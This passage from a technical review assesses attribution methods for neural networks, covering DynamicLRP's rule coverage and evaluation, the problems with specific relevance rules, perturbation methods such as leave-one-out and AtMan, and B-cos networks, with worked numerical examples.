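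The paper reports rules for 31,440 of 31,465 operations (99.92%) across 15 models, which included language, vision and audio models, a model that reads charts, and Mamba. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were the same kind of split operation in Mamba-130m, which has 24 layers, so there is probably one gap in each layer. The paper describes the missing rule as trivial to add, but until someone adds it, relevance may not pass correctly through any of the model's layers, even though 99.3% of its operations are covered. The 15 models include no mixture-of-experts model and no hybrid of attention and recurrence.

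Coverage shows only that a rule exists. *Always Keep Your Promises* tested the quality of the attributions on just four models, none of them Mamba or a model that combines images and text:

| Model | Test | DynamicLRP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ABPC | 1.77 | 1.69 (Zennit, another LRP library) |
| ViT-B-16 | ABPC | 1.46 | 1.46 (AttnLRP) |
| RoBERTa-large | Top token lies in marked answer | 93.7% | – |
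| Flan-T5-large | Top token lies in marked answer | 95.1% | – |

These tests provide little evidence about how well the method handles attention. VGG16 has no attention layers. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last product of each attention layer. On RoBERTa, the researchers switched AttnLRP's rules off. Only the Flan-T5 test used those rules, and it checked whether the method found the marked answer, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about which images were used with which vision model.

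Some of the paper's rules may cause problems. For additions, it suggests dividing relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If 3 and −1 add up to 2 and the relevance is 2, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the epsilon rule gives them 3 and −1. Both rules conserve relevance, but the absolute-value rule gives a positive score to an input that lowered the sum. Transformers have two residual additions in every block, so this could hide much of the evidence against a prediction.

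A rule for a single operation also doesn't depend on the layer around it. Model code often computes RMSNorm by multiplying the input by 1 over its root mean square. The LRP rule for normalisation gives all the relevance to the input, but a rule that splits relevance equally between the factors of a product would give the input only half. To choose the right rule, the attribution program has to detect that the multiplication is part of a normalisation layer.

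autoLRP, a library from 2026 that also works on operations, handles part of this problem by labelling the graph first. It can mark which factor in an attention product holds the softmax weights, for example, and then apply a rule meant for that case. It also reports an error when an operation has no rule. Its examples cover VGG-16, ViT-B/16, GPT-2 and BERT.

### Methods that need no rules

Perturbation methods need no rules, because they only change the input and run the model again. They work the same way whether the model uses experts, a running memory or ordinary attention. In the router example, leave-one-out would measure the full drop of 4.6, including the effect of switching experts. The main drawback is the number of runs.

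Perturbation does depend partly on the architecture, though, because removing a token can mean different things. In the state-space example, setting the second token to zero also sets its retention to zero, which erases the memory, so the output falls from 3 to 0. Leaving the token out keeps the memory at 4, and the output rises to 4. The second token therefore contributes 3 by the first definition and −1 by the second. AtMan works by suppressing attention to a token, so it doesn't apply to recurrent layers, which have no attention to suppress.

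Mehri and colleagues left perturbation methods out of their comparison, partly because they come close to optimising the removal tests directly, which makes them hard to compare fairly with other methods. They can still be used as a check. Before using LRP on a new architecture, one can compare its scores with the measured effects of removals on a small sample of inputs, which takes far fewer runs than explaining every input by perturbation.

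Another option is to build the model so that its attributions are simple. B-cos networks, which date from 2022, replace each linear step with one that also depends on how well the input lines up with the weights. For a weight vector $w$ of length 1, the output is

$$f(x) = (w \cdot x) \, |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and $B$ is a number above 1. The output is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as $x$. Training that rewards high scores for the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. There are no bias terms, and a stack of such layers amounts to multiplying the input by a single matrix $W(x)$ that depends on the input. Reading the contributions off this matrix gives scores that add up exactly to the output.

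The network's designers can therefore guarantee completeness without a separate propagation rule for each layer. But the scores treat $W(x)$ as fixed, as CP-LRP does with attention weights. For example, with $x = (3, 4)$, $w = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $B = 2$, the cosine is 0.96 and the output is about 4.61, with each input contributing 2.30. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3.17, and setting only the second to zero lowers it by 2.69. These effects differ even though the scores are equal, because zeroing each input also changes the cosine by a different amount.

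Such designs help only people who can train or convert a model, so they can't be used to explain an existing model with a different design. Training a model of any architecture on many examples with missing words or patches can also make such inputs less unfamiliar, so that removing words or patches later is a fairer test of what the model uses.
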